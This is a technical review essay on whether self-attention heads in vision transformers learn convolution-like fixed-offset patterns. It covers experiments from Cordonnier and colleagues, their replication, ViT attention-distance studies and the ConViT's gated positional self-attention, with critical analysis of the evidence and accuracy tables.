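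Some heads in the first two layers, and a few in the third, learned to focus on individual positions. Neither the encoding nor the starting vectors favoured this, so it was learned in a sense that the bumps of the quadratic heads were not. This is the paper's best evidence that training can produce the sharp heads that Lemma 1 assumes, although each head's pattern had to stay the same from image to image because attention ignored image content.

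Other heads spread their attention over broad or distant patterns. In the early version of their paper, Cordonnier and colleagues noted that this was most pronounced in layers 4 to 6, where they thought the network departed from convolution. These layers depart only from convolution with small kernels, since they are still convolutions in the wider sense. Cordonnier and colleagues also observed that few maps in the higher layers looked the same above and below the query, and suggested that telling up from down matters more for recognising objects than telling left from right. This is plausible for photographs, but they did not test it.

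The learned encoding scored two percentage points below the quadratic one. The quadratic score is also a row part plus a column part, so suitable learned vectors could have reproduced every quadratic head exactly, but training found a worse solution. With 50,000 training images, a fixed formula and a local start together worked better than learning a pattern from scratch. The comparison does not separate their effects, because Cordonnier and colleagues did not try quadratic heads with distant starting centres or learned vectors that began with a local pattern.

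### Adding content

The early version of the paper covered only networks whose attention did not depend on the image. Cordonnier and colleagues later added a network that also used the image's content, and so was much closer to the attention networks that had prompted their question. Each of its 54 heads gained a query matrix and a key matrix, each 400 × 400. Together these matrices contain about 17.3 million weights, which accounts for nearly all the growth from 12.3 to 29.5 million parameters.

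This was the only network in which training could have produced heads with no fixed offset. To see which heads had one, Cordonnier and colleagues compared each head's attention maps at two query positions, averaged over 100 test images. Some heads in layers 2 and 3 attended most strongly at the same offset from both queries. Others relied more on content, and the paper includes maps for single images with the query on a frog's head, a horse's head and a building in the background.

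The peaks in the average attention maps moved with the query, which rules out the explanation that these heads attend to objects. The main object in a CIFAR-10 picture is usually near the middle, so a head that attended to objects would have an average peak there wherever the query was.

A head that responds to content near the query is harder to rule out from the averages. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to look alike, so a head that attends to whatever resembles the query will often attend close by, and its average map will show a peak that follows the query. This peak would normally be centred on the query, so a peak at a different shift, such as one step to the left, is better evidence of an offset head than a peak at (0, 0).

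Even if a head's average attention peaks away from the query, the head may not keep a constant shift. Suppose one head puts 60% of its weight on the left-hand neighbour in every image. Another puts all its weight there in 60 of the 100 images and attends to scattered positions in the other 40. Both have an average weight of 0.6 at that shift, but only the first is an offset head. The variation between images would distinguish them, but Cordonnier and colleagues did not measure it. Their single-image maps help a little, but cover only a few examples. They also don't report how many heads keep a constant shift, so they give no figure to support their claim that attention layers "often" learn to perform convolution.

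The network's low accuracy is another reason for caution. At 87.1%, it made about twice as many errors as ResNet18, and heads in a poorly trained network may attend differently from those in a good one. Cordonnier and colleagues found this model harder to train, probably, they thought, because it had more parameters. They reported accuracy only on the test images, so it is unclear whether the network failed to fit its training data or fitted them well but generalised badly.

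### Stretched bumps and the pruning test

Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a version of the quadratic network with the five-number encoding, which allows elliptical bumps, to see whether heads would form patterns that convolutional networks do not have. Many did, especially in the higher layers, but accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.8% for round bumps. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, which is small enough to be chance.

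Some heads in this network ended up with extreme shapes. A few attended almost evenly to the whole image, and others to a very thin stripe. Cordonnier and colleagues suspected that these heads did nothing useful and removed them to find out. They used two criteria, both based on the matrix Σ⁻¹ that sets how fast a head's attention falls off in each direction:

- The larger of the matrix's two eigenvalues was below 10⁻⁵. For such a head centred on one corner of the 16 × 16 grid, the score at the opposite corner is only about 0.002 lower, so its attention is practically uniform.
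- The ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller was above 10⁵. The Gaussian is then more than 300 times as long as it is wide, and the head attends to a stripe across the image.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Heads left | 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Fifteen of the 54 heads met one of the criteria. Removing them lowered accuracy slightly at first, which Cordonnier and colleagues thought was because the layers' constant terms no longer fitted. This makes sense for the uniform heads, since each adds the same vector at every position and the network would have adjusted its constants to that addition. After a few more epochs of training at a tenth of the previous learning rate, accuracy returned to 93.4%. Cordonnier and colleagues put the saving in parameters and operations at a quarter, but their own figures give about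 a fifth. The reduction of 2.4 million parameters is exactly the number in 15 matrices of 400 × 400.

A layer with fewer than nine heads cannot express every 3 × 3 convolution, by the counting argument behind Lemma 3. After pruning, only the last layer still had nine heads, yet the network's accuracy remained within half a percentage point of ResNet18's. The network therefore did not need a full set of nine offset heads in each layer to perform well. The unpruned network probably lacked such sets too, because heads that attend uniformly or in stripes are poor substitutes for a head fixed on one neighbour.

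This is evidence against the strictest reading of the paper, that trained attention layers rebuild the 3 × 3 kernels of a convolutional network, but it is compatible with a looser reading, that the layers combine information from a few learned shifts, with fewer shifts in some layers than in others.

The test does not show how much the remaining heads matter, because Cordonnier and colleagues did not remove 15 compact heads from the same network for comparison. If accuracy had recovered just as well after that, the network would have had more heads than it needed, and the shape of the removed heads would have been irrelevant. A lasting loss of accuracy would have been direct evidence that the network relied on heads with a definite offset.

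### An independent replication

Varma and Prabhu (2021), in *[Re] On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, repeated most of these experiments for the 2020 ML Reproducibility Challenge. They wrote their own code and checked it against the original code. ReScience C, a journal devoted to replications, published their report with a public review. Two earlier versions on the Weights & Biases website describe the same study, so they don't count as separate replications.

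In their replication, Varma and Prabhu reproduced accuracies that were all within 1% of the published values. With the quadratic encoding, heads again formed a grid around the query, close in the first two layers and farther out in the later ones. With learned position vectors and no content, some heads again attended to individual positions. With content, some heads relied on position and others on what the image showed. The replication's averaged maps cover 50 test images, with the query at the centre of the picture.

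The attention maps differed from the published ones in some respects. The original code for drawing them was not available, and Varma and Prabhu received no reply when they asked about the differences. In their network with content, the heads in the last two layers were "very sparse", and they concluded that these heads captured no information. Sparsity alone does not show this, since a perfect offset head puts all its weight on one position. Removing the heads would have been a better test. The stretched bumps also produced thin stripes and nearly uniform heads in the replication. However, Varma and Prabhu reported no pruning, and their published code, *Self Attention and Convolutions*, includes no configuration for it, so the pruning result rests on the original experiment alone.

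Varma and Prabhu also introduced a map that averages a head's attention over all query positions to show which parts of an image the head favours. This map is no use for finding offset heads, because away from the borders it is flat whatever the offset. For example, a head that always attends to the left-hand neighbour attends to each of these positions exactly once as the query moves across the image.

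Varma and Prabhu explained the low accuracy of the network with content somewhat differently from the original explanation. They attributed it to the weak inductive bias of attention, which they thought requires more training data to overcome, and to attention matrices so flexible that they encourage overfitting. They then tried a modified design that used the same weights in all six layers and computed the keys only once. It had about a fifth of the parameters, and they reported accuracy gains of at least 5% over the corresponding unmodified networks. This fits the suspicion that too many parameters were the problem, although computing the keys only once may also have helped.

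Varma and Prabhu saw a striking resemblance to convolution in the modified network, with heads that attended to distinct positions near the query in early layers and farther away in later ones. But if the layers share all their weights, a head that scores positions alone would prefer the same shift in every layer. The change with depth must then come from the patch vectors, which differ from layer to layer, so these heads cannot have been responding to position alone. The map also shows only one image and one query, which is not enough to establish a fixed offset.

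The replication used the same small images as the original because long training times made other datasets difficult to try. Cordonnier and colleagues had wanted to repeat their experiments on ImageNet but lacked the computing resources.

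## 2020 and 2021: measuring how far heads look in vision transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues described their 2020 vision transformer as very similar to the network that Cordonnier and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. The main differences were larger patches (at least 14 × 14 pixels instead of 2 × 2) and more training images (up to 303 million instead of 50,000).

A ViT also lacks the relative encoding of the CIFAR-10 networks, so a head that attends mostly at a fixed shift must compute that shift from two learned absolute position vectors. An offset head in a trained ViT is therefore stronger evidence of learned locality than one in the CIFAR-10 networks. It is also harder to predict from theory, because Theorem 1 assumes a relative encoding.

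### Mean attention distance

With 144 heads in a ViT-Base and 384 in a ViT-Large, Dosovitskiy and colleagues summarised each head by a single number. For one image with N patches, the mean attention distance of head h is

D(h) = (1/N) Σq Σk aₕ(q, k) ‖k − q‖

The outer sum averages the attention-weighted distance over all queries, and the result is then averaged over a set of images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared this average distance to the receptive field of a convolutional network, the area of the image that can affect one output.

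On a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel patches, a head that attends evenly to the whole image has a mean attention distance of about 7.3 patches, or 117 pixels. This is a useful reference point because such a head has no spatial preference.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far each head attended over 128 images in a model with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to much of the image, which no early convolutional layer can do, while others attended to small regions "at or near the query location". Attention distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely across the image.

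Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured hybrid models, in which a ResNet processes the image first and the transformer works on its output. Strongly local heads were less pronounced in these models. The researchers suggested that the local heads of an ordinary ViT may serve a similar function to early convolutional layers. This is a reasonable inference, because there is less need for heads to combine neighbouring pixels once convolutions have done so. But the comparison shows only that local heads and early convolutions overlap in function. It doesn't establish whether the heads attend to fixed offsets or blur their surroundings, since either kind of head would become redundant in a hybrid.

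### Local heads and the size of the training set

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues examined whether these early local heads depend on the amount of training data in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). They averaged each head's attention distance over 5,000 images and compared the two lowest layers with the two highest. Most of their models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million labelled images. In those models, the lowest layers contained both local and global heads, and every head in the highest layers was global.

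When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger models, ViT-L/16 (the Large model with 16 × 16 patches) and ViT-H/14 (the Huge model with 14 × 14 patches), did not develop local heads in their lowest layers, although the smaller ViT-B/32 did. The table lists these findings alongside the ImageNet accuracies that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had published for the same designs.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Patch grid | Early local heads, ImageNet only | Accuracy, ImageNet only | Accuracy after JFT-300M |
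|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 86 | 7 × 7 | Yes | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 14 × 14 | No | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | 16 × 16 | No | not given | 88.0% |

Raghu and colleagues concluded that using local information early is important for strong performance. They argued that without JFT-300M, the two large models lacked local heads and did much worse, whereas ViT-B/32 had local heads and did about equally well with or without the larger dataset. The published accuracies support this only loosely. ViT-B/32 still gained 7 points from the larger dataset, compared with 11 for ViT-L/16. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 without early local heads was 3 points more accurate than ViT-B/32 with them. Patch size probably explains much of that difference, since ViT-B/16 reached 77.9%. Still, if the models that Raghu and colleagues inspected performed like the published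 ones, the presence of early local heads does not reliably predict which of two models classifies better.

The comparison also varies training length and regularisation, not just the number of images. On the schedules that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published, a large model passed over JFT-300M 14 times, or 4.2 billion training examples. A model trained on ImageNet passed over 1.3 million images 300 times, or about 390 million examples. The first therefore took roughly eleven times as many training steps, with weaker regularisation. Local heads may depend on long training as much as on varied data. They also don't require a huge dataset, since Santiago Toledo and Martínez obtained them in a small ViT by changing only the augmentation.

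Another experiment suggests that the early layers need far fewer than 300 million images. Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/32 on fractions of JFT-300M and compared each layer's output with that of a model trained on the full set. With 3% of the data, about 9 million images, the lower layers were already very similar, while the higher layers needed much more. If similar outputs imply similar attention, a ViT-L/16 needs between 1.3 and 9 million images to learn local heads. That assumption is weakly supported, however, because the comparison did not include attention distances.

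The closest evidence to a comparison with convolution comes from the first layer's heads. Raghu and colleagues ordered these heads by attention distance, took subsets from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. They used centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two layers' outputs vary over the same images. The similarity fell steadily as the subsets became more global, so local heads compute features more like those of early convolutions than global heads do. But local heads need not have fixed offsets to do this, because a head that averages its neighbourhood also produces features that depend only on a small area of the image.

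### What distance and entropy leave out

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight, whatever the distance:

E(h) = −(1/N) Σq Σk aₕ(q, k) ln aₕ(q, k)

A head that puts all its weight on one patch has an entropy of 0, and a head that attends evenly to n patches has an entropy of ln n. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of patches in the image, so that even attention to the whole image scores 1. On a 14 × 14 grid, ln N is about 5.28.

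The table gives both measures for five invented heads on that grid. The values for the first three ignore border effects. The last column shows the average weight each head puts on the shift it weights most.

| Where the head attends | Distance (patches) | Normalised entropy | Weight at favourite shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch three steps to the right | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly over the 61 patches nearest the query | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
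| A patch three steps left, right, up or down, depending on content | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same patch near the middle of the image, from every query | 5.4 | 0 | 0.02 |
| The query patch itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Distance alone cannot separate the first three heads, and entropy separates only the second from the other two. The fourth head attends to the same target for every query, so its offset changes with each query, but these two measures would not distinguish it from a sharp head with a long, fixed offset.

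The last head has the lowest possible distance, so it would count as perfectly local. It is an offset head with a shift of (0, 0), and a layer made up of such heads is a 1 × 1 convolution, which does not combine neighbouring patches. Such a head also contributes little, because every ViT layer already adds its input to its output and so passes on each patch's own vector. The phrase "at or near the query location" covers both this head and one fixed on an adjacent patch, although the difference between them is large in a comparison with convolution.

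Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* that mean distance averages out too much spatial detail. They instead profiled how much attention a head gives to patches one step away, two steps away and so on. This profile distinguishes the first two heads in the table, since the first puts all its weight at three steps and the second spreads it over several distances. It does not distinguish the first head from the third, because it measures distance but not direction.

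Recent work still uses distance and entropy, but more cautiously. Mannes and colleagues compared heads that rebuild position information in the later layers with heads that carry it forward. They had reason to expect the rebuilding heads to attend farther across the image, but in all four models these heads attended 0.05 to 0.87 patches nearer and had lower entropy. Mannes and colleagues add that the statistics "do not explain what the rebuilding heads compute".

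Most of the evidence of learned locality from 2020 and 2021 shows that heads in trained ViTs attend to nearby patches, but not that they attend at fixed shifts. The same is true of the nonlocality curves that d'Ascoli and colleagues plotted for DeiT and ConViT, since nonlocality is another version of mean attention distance.

### A test for offset heads

A test for offset heads has to keep the direction of attention, so it must average attention weights by shift before reducing them to a single number. For each shift δ, let Gₕ(δ) be the average of aₕ(q, q + δ) over many images and over every query q for which q + δ lies inside the grid. The weights exclude the class token and sum to one over the patches. The shift with the largest average is the candidate for the head's centre of attention Δ, and Gₕ(Δ) is the average weight at that shift.

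Shifts that few queries can use may produce false peaks. On a 14 × 14 grid, 182 queries have a neighbour to the right, but only the top-left patch has another patch 13 rows down and 13 columns across. A head that always attends to the bottom-right corner therefore has an average attention of 1 at the shift (13, 13), based on a single query. Leaving out shifts that fewer than, say, half the queries can use removes this problem but misses any offset heads with very long shifts.

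A high enough average weight at Δ shows that most attention maps concentrate on that same shift. Suppose the average is m. No single weight can exceed 1, so the share of maps that put more than half their weight at Δ must be at least 2m − 1. That share is at least 80% when m = 0.9, but the bound is only 20% when m = 0.6, so a head with the lower average may be sharp in only some images.

For such heads, the next step is to count how often the largest weight falls exactly at Δ, separately for different images and different parts of the grid. *exBERT* (2019), a tool for inspecting language models, includes a similar count for a head that appeared to attend to the following word, and the head did so in 50 of 50 cases. Images have two dimensions, so an image version must check both the row and the column of the shift.

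This count is weaker evidence for images than for text, because neighbouring patches in natural images often look alike. One remedy is to shuffle the patch contents while leaving the position vectors in place. The attention of a head that depends on position still peaks at Δ, while that of a head that depends on similarity moves with the similar patches. This works best in the first few layers, because deeper in the network a shuffled image produces patch vectors unlike any from training, and a head's behaviour on them may be weak evidence of its normal role.

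None of this shows that the network uses the head. Testing that requires removing the head, measuring the loss, and comparing the result with removing other heads from the same layer. Cordonnier and colleagues did not make this comparison when they pruned their CIFAR-10 network. Li and colleagues provide suitable measures. They remove a head by setting its attention matrix to zero, then record the changes in the probability of the correct class, in the whole set of predicted probabilities, and in the layer's output, which they measure separately for the class token and the patches. Removing an important head may change its layer's output considerably but the final prediction hardly at all, since heads in later layers can compensate.

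They also remove parts of a head's attention, for example only the weights between patches. These are the relevant weights for an offset head, because any resemblance to convolution doesn't involve the class token.

Replacing the attention weights that the head computes for each image with the fixed pattern Gₕ(k − q) is a stricter test than removing them. A true offset head should produce nearly the same output after the replacement. A large loss of accuracy would mean that the content-dependent part of the head's attention mattered.

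### Offset heads in published classifications

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) carried out the first step of this test on full-sized vision transformers. For each head, they took the attention map of every patch in 5,000 ImageNet images, shifted each map so that its query lay at the centre, and averaged the maps. The average shows how much the head attends to each offset from the query. With 196 queries per image, each average combines 980,000 maps. A head that attends to the middle of the photograph whatever the query cannot produce a sharp peak in this average.

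They distinguished four kinds of local head:

- Strict heads attend almost entirely to the query patch.
- Soft heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it.
- Axial heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along the rows, the columns or both.
- Offset heads attend to a point or region displaced from the query, vertically or horizontally.

Mean distance would give a strict head a score near zero and could easily give the other three the same score.

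Walmer and colleagues studied six ViT-B/16 models trained in different ways. One was trained on labelled images and one on images paired with captions (CLIP). Two were trained to match altered views of the same image (DINO and MoCo-v3), and two to fill in missing parts of an image (MAE and BEiT). Offset heads appeared in all six, which shows that they can form without class labels. This result is also much better evidence for learned offsets than the distance measurements, because the ViT's architecture and starting weights do not favour any direction.

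They inferred that offset heads are "fundamentally necessary" for ViTs because a soft head is symmetrical, so it can detect that one feature is near another but not which side it is on. In the case of an edge filter, if a head averages the left and right neighbours equally, swapping them leaves its output unchanged, and no later layer can recover the direction from that output alone. But other heads could supply the direction, for instance by attending to a whole row on one side of the query. Offset heads appeared in six models, which shows that training readily produces them, but showing that a ViT needs them would require an experiment that removes them or prevents them from forming.

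Walmer and colleagues found more global heads in the first layers of all six models than in layers 3 to 6, so attention does not simply go from local to global with depth. After layer 6, attention distances rose again in the models trained on labels, captions or matching views. They stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, whose last layers still had a mixture of local and global heads, presumably because filling in a missing patch requires local detail up to the last layer and classifying an image does not.

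Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, found offset heads with a different method. Their tool plots a head's query and key vectors as points in the same plane, placed so that a query usually lies close to the keys it scores highly. Colouring the points by the row or column of their patches then shows which heads depend on position. In a ViT with 32 × 32 patches, they identified four of the 144 heads, all in layers 1 and 2, that group patches with their nearest neighbours to the left, to the right, above and below.

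These four shifts form a cross, whereas a 3 × 3 kernel also has a centre and four corners. Each layer adds its input to its output, which preserves the centre, but only as an unchanged copy rather than through its own learned matrix. Two successive layers can reach a corner. If a head in layer 1 brings in the left neighbour and a head in layer 2 then attends to the patch above, the result includes information from the patch diagonally above and to the left. The network can therefore cover a 3 × 3 area with fewer than nine heads, but it cannot give every cell an independent matrix as a convolution does.

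In layers 3 and 4, Yeh and colleagues found heads that attended to all the patches in the query's row or column. They concluded that the model often processes an image row by row and column by column, like an elongated filter rather than a square one. These heads depend on position but don't attend at one fixed shift from the query, so they are not offset heads. Other heads responded to content. One matched patches by hue, another by brightness, and another by the frequency and angle of a striped pattern. The tool displays only ten images per head for this model, which gives 490 queries, enough to notice a strong pattern but too few to establish how rarely it fails.

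Li and colleagues also describe heads in layer 1 that attend to the patch on the right, on the left, above or below. They group heads automatically by training a network to compress each attention matrix and then clustering the compressed versions. Offset heads are easy to recognise in an attention matrix because a ViT lists its patches row by row. On a 14 × 14 grid, a head that always attends to the right-hand neighbour fills the line of cells just beside the main diagonal, and one that always attends to the patch below fills a line 14 cells away. Li and colleagues separate patterns that stay the same whatever the image shows from those that follow its content, a distinction that mean distance does not capture.

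All these classifications assign a role to each head individually. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that a single head is the wrong unit, because information may be spread across heads that each contribute a partial, entangled signal. By Lemma 3, blurred heads can jointly reproduce an exact convolution even if none of them puts nearly all its weight on one shift, as a clear offset head does. Counting sharp heads can therefore underestimate how much convolution a layer can perform. Finding the rest would require taking the average maps of all the heads in a layer and checking, for each shift in the kernel, whether some weighted sum of the maps isolates it.

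## 2021: gated positional self-attention and the ConViT

In an ordinary ViT, the only way to tell how much a head relies on position is to study its attention maps. d'Ascoli and colleagues made this easier with the ConViT, in which each head has a learned number that sets the share of its attention based on position. They used the quadratic encoding from Cordonnier and colleagues' proof to make the heads attend locally at the start of training, which could then change this behavior.

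### Why position swamps content in a single softmax

Attention with a relative position encoding normally adds the content score to the position score v · r(δ) and applies one softmax to the sum. With the quadratic encoding, the position score falls by α times the squared distance from the head's centre. At α = 1, a patch five steps from the centre has a position score 25 lower than the patch at the centre, so its content score would have to be 25 higher to get the same weight. The ConViT's initial random query and key matrices produce content scores that typically differ by only about 0.2 between patches.

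This imbalance is hard to correct through training because the distant patch's weight is below 10⁻¹¹, so its score receives almost no gradient. Training could instead widen the head's attention by lowering α, but content can't matter until that happens.

d'Ascoli and colleagues tested ordinary positional attention in their Base-sized model, which they trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The local start put it well ahead of DeiT early in training, but DeiT later caught up and overtook it. They report that the heads stayed in their convolutional arrangement and ignored content, although they don't show the attention maps. The accuracy curves alone show that this model's early advantage did not last, not why.

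### Two softmaxes and a gate

Gated positional self-attention, or GPSA, computes separate content and position maps and then mixes them:

a(q, k) = (1 − σ(λ)) · softmaxₖ(content score) + σ(λ) · softmaxₖ(v · r(δ))

σ(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ))

Each head learns its own λ. The function σ turns λ into the head's gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of attention that depends on position. Every head starts with λ = 1, so its gate starts at 0.73. If the position map then gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and the content map gives it 0.1, the combined weight is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.

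Suppose a distant patch has a weight of 0.8 in the content map but only 0.000001 in the position map. Under GPSA it gets about 0.22 of the head's attention. A single softmax would in effect multiply the two weights, giving the first patch over 100,000 times as much attention as the distant one. The gate therefore lets content influence attention however sharp the position map is.

The mixture already sums to one, because both maps do and their shares add up to one. The published formula and the copy of the released code on Hugging Face still end with a normalisation step, which can only correct rounding errors.

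Mixing the maps also makes it hard for a GPSA head to limit content matching to nearby patches, because the head splits its attention between a fixed neighbourhood and matching patches anywhere in the image. *Translution* (2025) compares GPSA with the Swin Transformer and CoAtNet, which add a learned number for each shift to the content score before the softmax. A head in those models can attend to the best match among nearby patches, since a patch needs a good score for both content and position. A GPSA head's gate is also the same for every image and every query.

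### The network and its starting weights

The ConViT is a DeiT with GPSA in the first 10 of its 12 attention layers and ordinary attention in the last two. The three-number encoding r(δ) is fixed, and each head learns the three weights in v, which determine its centre and width. The Tiny, Small and Base models (Ti, S and B) have 4, 9 and 16 heads per layer, to mimic 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 kernels. In the Small model, the position weights and gates of all 90 GPSA heads account for 360 of its roughly 27 million parameters.

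The class token has no offset, so d'Ascoli and colleagues add it only after the tenth layer, whereas DeiT includes it from the start. They also tried including it from the start as an extra patch that every head attended to, but results were worse. They kept DeiT's absolute position vectors, which add little computation.

A larger starting value of λ would have made the heads more purely positional, but they might have stayed that way. The gate's slope with respect to λ is σ(λ)(1 − σ(λ)), which is about 0.20 at λ = 1 but only 0.00005 at λ = 10, where training could barely move the gate.

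With a gate of 0.73, the network starts out much blurrier than a convolution. The code on Hugging Face sets α to 1 in all three models. Away from the image border, a head's position map in the Small model gives its target patch a weight of 0.32. After mixing with content attention, the target gets about 0.23 and each of its four neighbours about 0.09. The 27% of attention that depends on content is spread almost evenly over the image because the content scores are initially very similar.

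Because the Tiny and Base models have even kernel widths, the code initially centres their heads halfway between patches. These are therefore not offset heads in the strict sense. The Tiny model's four heads are centred on (±½, ±½), so each gives equal weight to four patches, including the query patch, until training moves the centres. The published illustration of a four-head layer instead shows the heads centred on the diagonal neighbours, at (±1, ±1).

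The value matrices start as the identity, so each head initially passes on only its own block of 48 channels. Each channel in the starting layer therefore comes from only one blurred shift, while a general convolution combines every channel from every shift.

### Accuracy against DeiT

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained models of six sizes on ImageNet for 300 epochs. In the sizes marked with a plus sign, the ConViT and DeiT have the same number of heads and 64 channels per head.

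| Size | Heads, DeiT / ConViT | Parameters (millions), DeiT / ConViT | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti | 3 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| Ti+ | 4 / 4 | 10 / 10 | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| S | 6 / 9 | 22 / 27 | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| S+ | 9 / 9 | 48 / 48 | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| B | 12 / 16 | 86 / 86 | 81.8% | 82.4% |
| B+ | 16 / 16 | 152 / 152 | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The ConViT was more accurate at every size, but its largest leads were over poorly trained baselines. DeiT-S+ has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-S but scored 0.8 points lower, and DeiT-B+ scored 4.3 points below DeiT-B. To fit the plus models on eight GPUs and keep training stable, d'Ascoli and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0004 and halved the batch size to 512 images. They took the results to mean that the ConViT is less sensitive to such changes. That robustness is useful in practice,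 but the 3.2-point lead at S+ partly reflects training settings that suited DeiT badly.

The standard models avoid this problem because they used settings tuned for DeiT. ConViT led DeiT by 0.9 points for Ti, 0.6 for B and 1.5 for S, but ConViT-S also had more heads and about a fifth more parameters than DeiT-S, and did about a quarter more arithmetic.

GPSA also slows the network down. The ConViTs processed images at 51% to 84% of the speed of the corresponding DeiTs. The extra accuracy can still be worth the time, because ConViT-S+ was both faster and slightly more accurate than the larger DeiT-B. The speeds are probably rough, since ConViT-S+ is also listed as faster than the smaller ConViT-S.

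### Training on fewer images

If initializing attention to be local supplies knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn from data, it should help most when data are scarce. To test this, d'Ascoli and colleagues kept only a fraction of the images in each ImageNet class and increased the number of epochs to compensate. At 5%, the models trained on about 65 images per class for 6,000 epochs.

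| Share of ImageNet | DeiT-S | ConViT-S | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 |

The paper's text gives slightly different accuracies for the 10% models, 46.5% for DeiT and 59.5% for the ConViT, but the gap is large either way. d'Ascoli and colleagues also cite Zhai and colleagues, who searched through several thousand convolutional models, the best of which reached 56.4% with 10% of the data.

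ConViT-S is larger than DeiT-S, but size does not explain its advantage. At S+, where the two models have the same number of heads and parameters, the ConViT scored 59.7% when trained on 10% of the data, and DeiT scored 47.8%. This 11.9-point gap is almost the same as at S.

### Which parts of the design help

These comparisons change the GPSA layers, the gates, the local initialization and the late insertion of the class token all at once. D'Ascoli and colleagues removed some of these in turn from ConViT-S+. To remove the gating, they fixed λ at 0, so that every head weighted position and content equally. In two further variants, they froze the GPSA layers and trained only the rest of the network.

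| Variant | Full ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT: learned gates, local start | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Fixed gates, local start | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| Learned gates, random start | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Fixed gates, random start | 81.6% | 54.6% |
| DeiT | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Frozen GPSA layers, local start | 78.6% | 54.3% |
| Frozen GPSA layers, random start | 73.7% | 44.8% |

Most of the improvement over DeiT remained without the local start. With fixed gates and a random start, the network was 2.5 points better than DeiT on full ImageNet, out of a total gain of 3.1, and 6.8 points better on 10% of the data, out of 11.9. Giving each head a separate position map apparently helps even when the network has to learn the pattern. Part of this gain may come from the late class token, which all the GPSA variants have. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't report results for a DeiT with a late class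 token, which would have shown how much.

The local start mattered more when data were scarce. With learned gates, it added 0.8 points on full ImageNet and 2.8 on the 10% subset. Learning the gates added 2.3 points on the subset, with or without the local start. On full ImageNet, learning the gates changed the result by +0.2 points with the local start and −0.2 without it, but these differences are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

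In the code on Hugging Face, the function that places the heads' centres also sets the value matrices to the identity. If the random-start variants skipped this function, they lost both settings, and some of the local start's 2.8-point effect could come from the value matrices rather than the heads' positions.

The frozen variants learn no attention in their first ten layers. With the local initialization, the frozen network still reached 78.6% accuracy, half a point below DeiT, and when trained on 10% of the data it beat DeiT by 6.5 points. d'Ascoli and colleagues concluded that replacing the attention layers with random "convolutions" hardly affects performance, and asked whether attention is the key to the success of vision transformers.

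That conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. The DeiT in this comparison is the poorly trained S+ model, which did worse than the much smaller DeiT-S. The frozen network's closest counterpart is the variant with fixed gates and a local initialization, whose attention layers were trained. That variant scored 3.4 points higher than the frozen network on full ImageNet and 3.1 points higher on the subset. Training ten of the twelve attention layers therefore still helped, though less than one might expect.

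On full ImageNet, starting the GPSA layers with local rather than random attention raised accuracy by 4.9 points when the layers were frozen, but by only 0.4 points when they were trained with the same fixed gates. With enough images, training can make up for nearly all the disadvantage of a random start, although equal accuracy does not imply that the heads learn the same patterns.

Another experiment varied the locality strength and the number of GPSA layers in models trained on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. Final accuracy rose with both, and after 20 epochs a model with nine GPSA layers was nearly twice as accurate as one with none. d'Ascoli and colleagues summarised the result as "the more convolutional, the better". But 100 classes contain only about a tenth of the ImageNet images, and their results show that starting with local attention helps less as the amount of data grows,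 so the best locality strength for the full dataset could be lower.

### How far heads attended during training

D'Ascoli and colleagues tracked the mean attention distance of each layer in DeiT-S and ConViT-S to see whether training itself favours locality. They averaged this distance over 1,024 images and all the heads in a layer.

DeiT's attention distance fell in every layer during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones. The early fall is evidence that DeiT learned to attend locally. The attention maps show only that attention became local, although d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the network as becoming more "convolutional". In maps averaged over 100 images, most first-layer heads attended mainly to the query patch and put the rest of their weight on the patches immediately around it.

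In the ConViT, the attention distance rose in all ten GPSA layers but ended lower than in DeiT. The first layer and the last GPSA layers moved furthest from their local start, while the layers in between, especially the second, stayed more local. In both designs, the first layers ended with a much longer attention distance in the Base model than in the Tiny model, so early layers do not always stay local.

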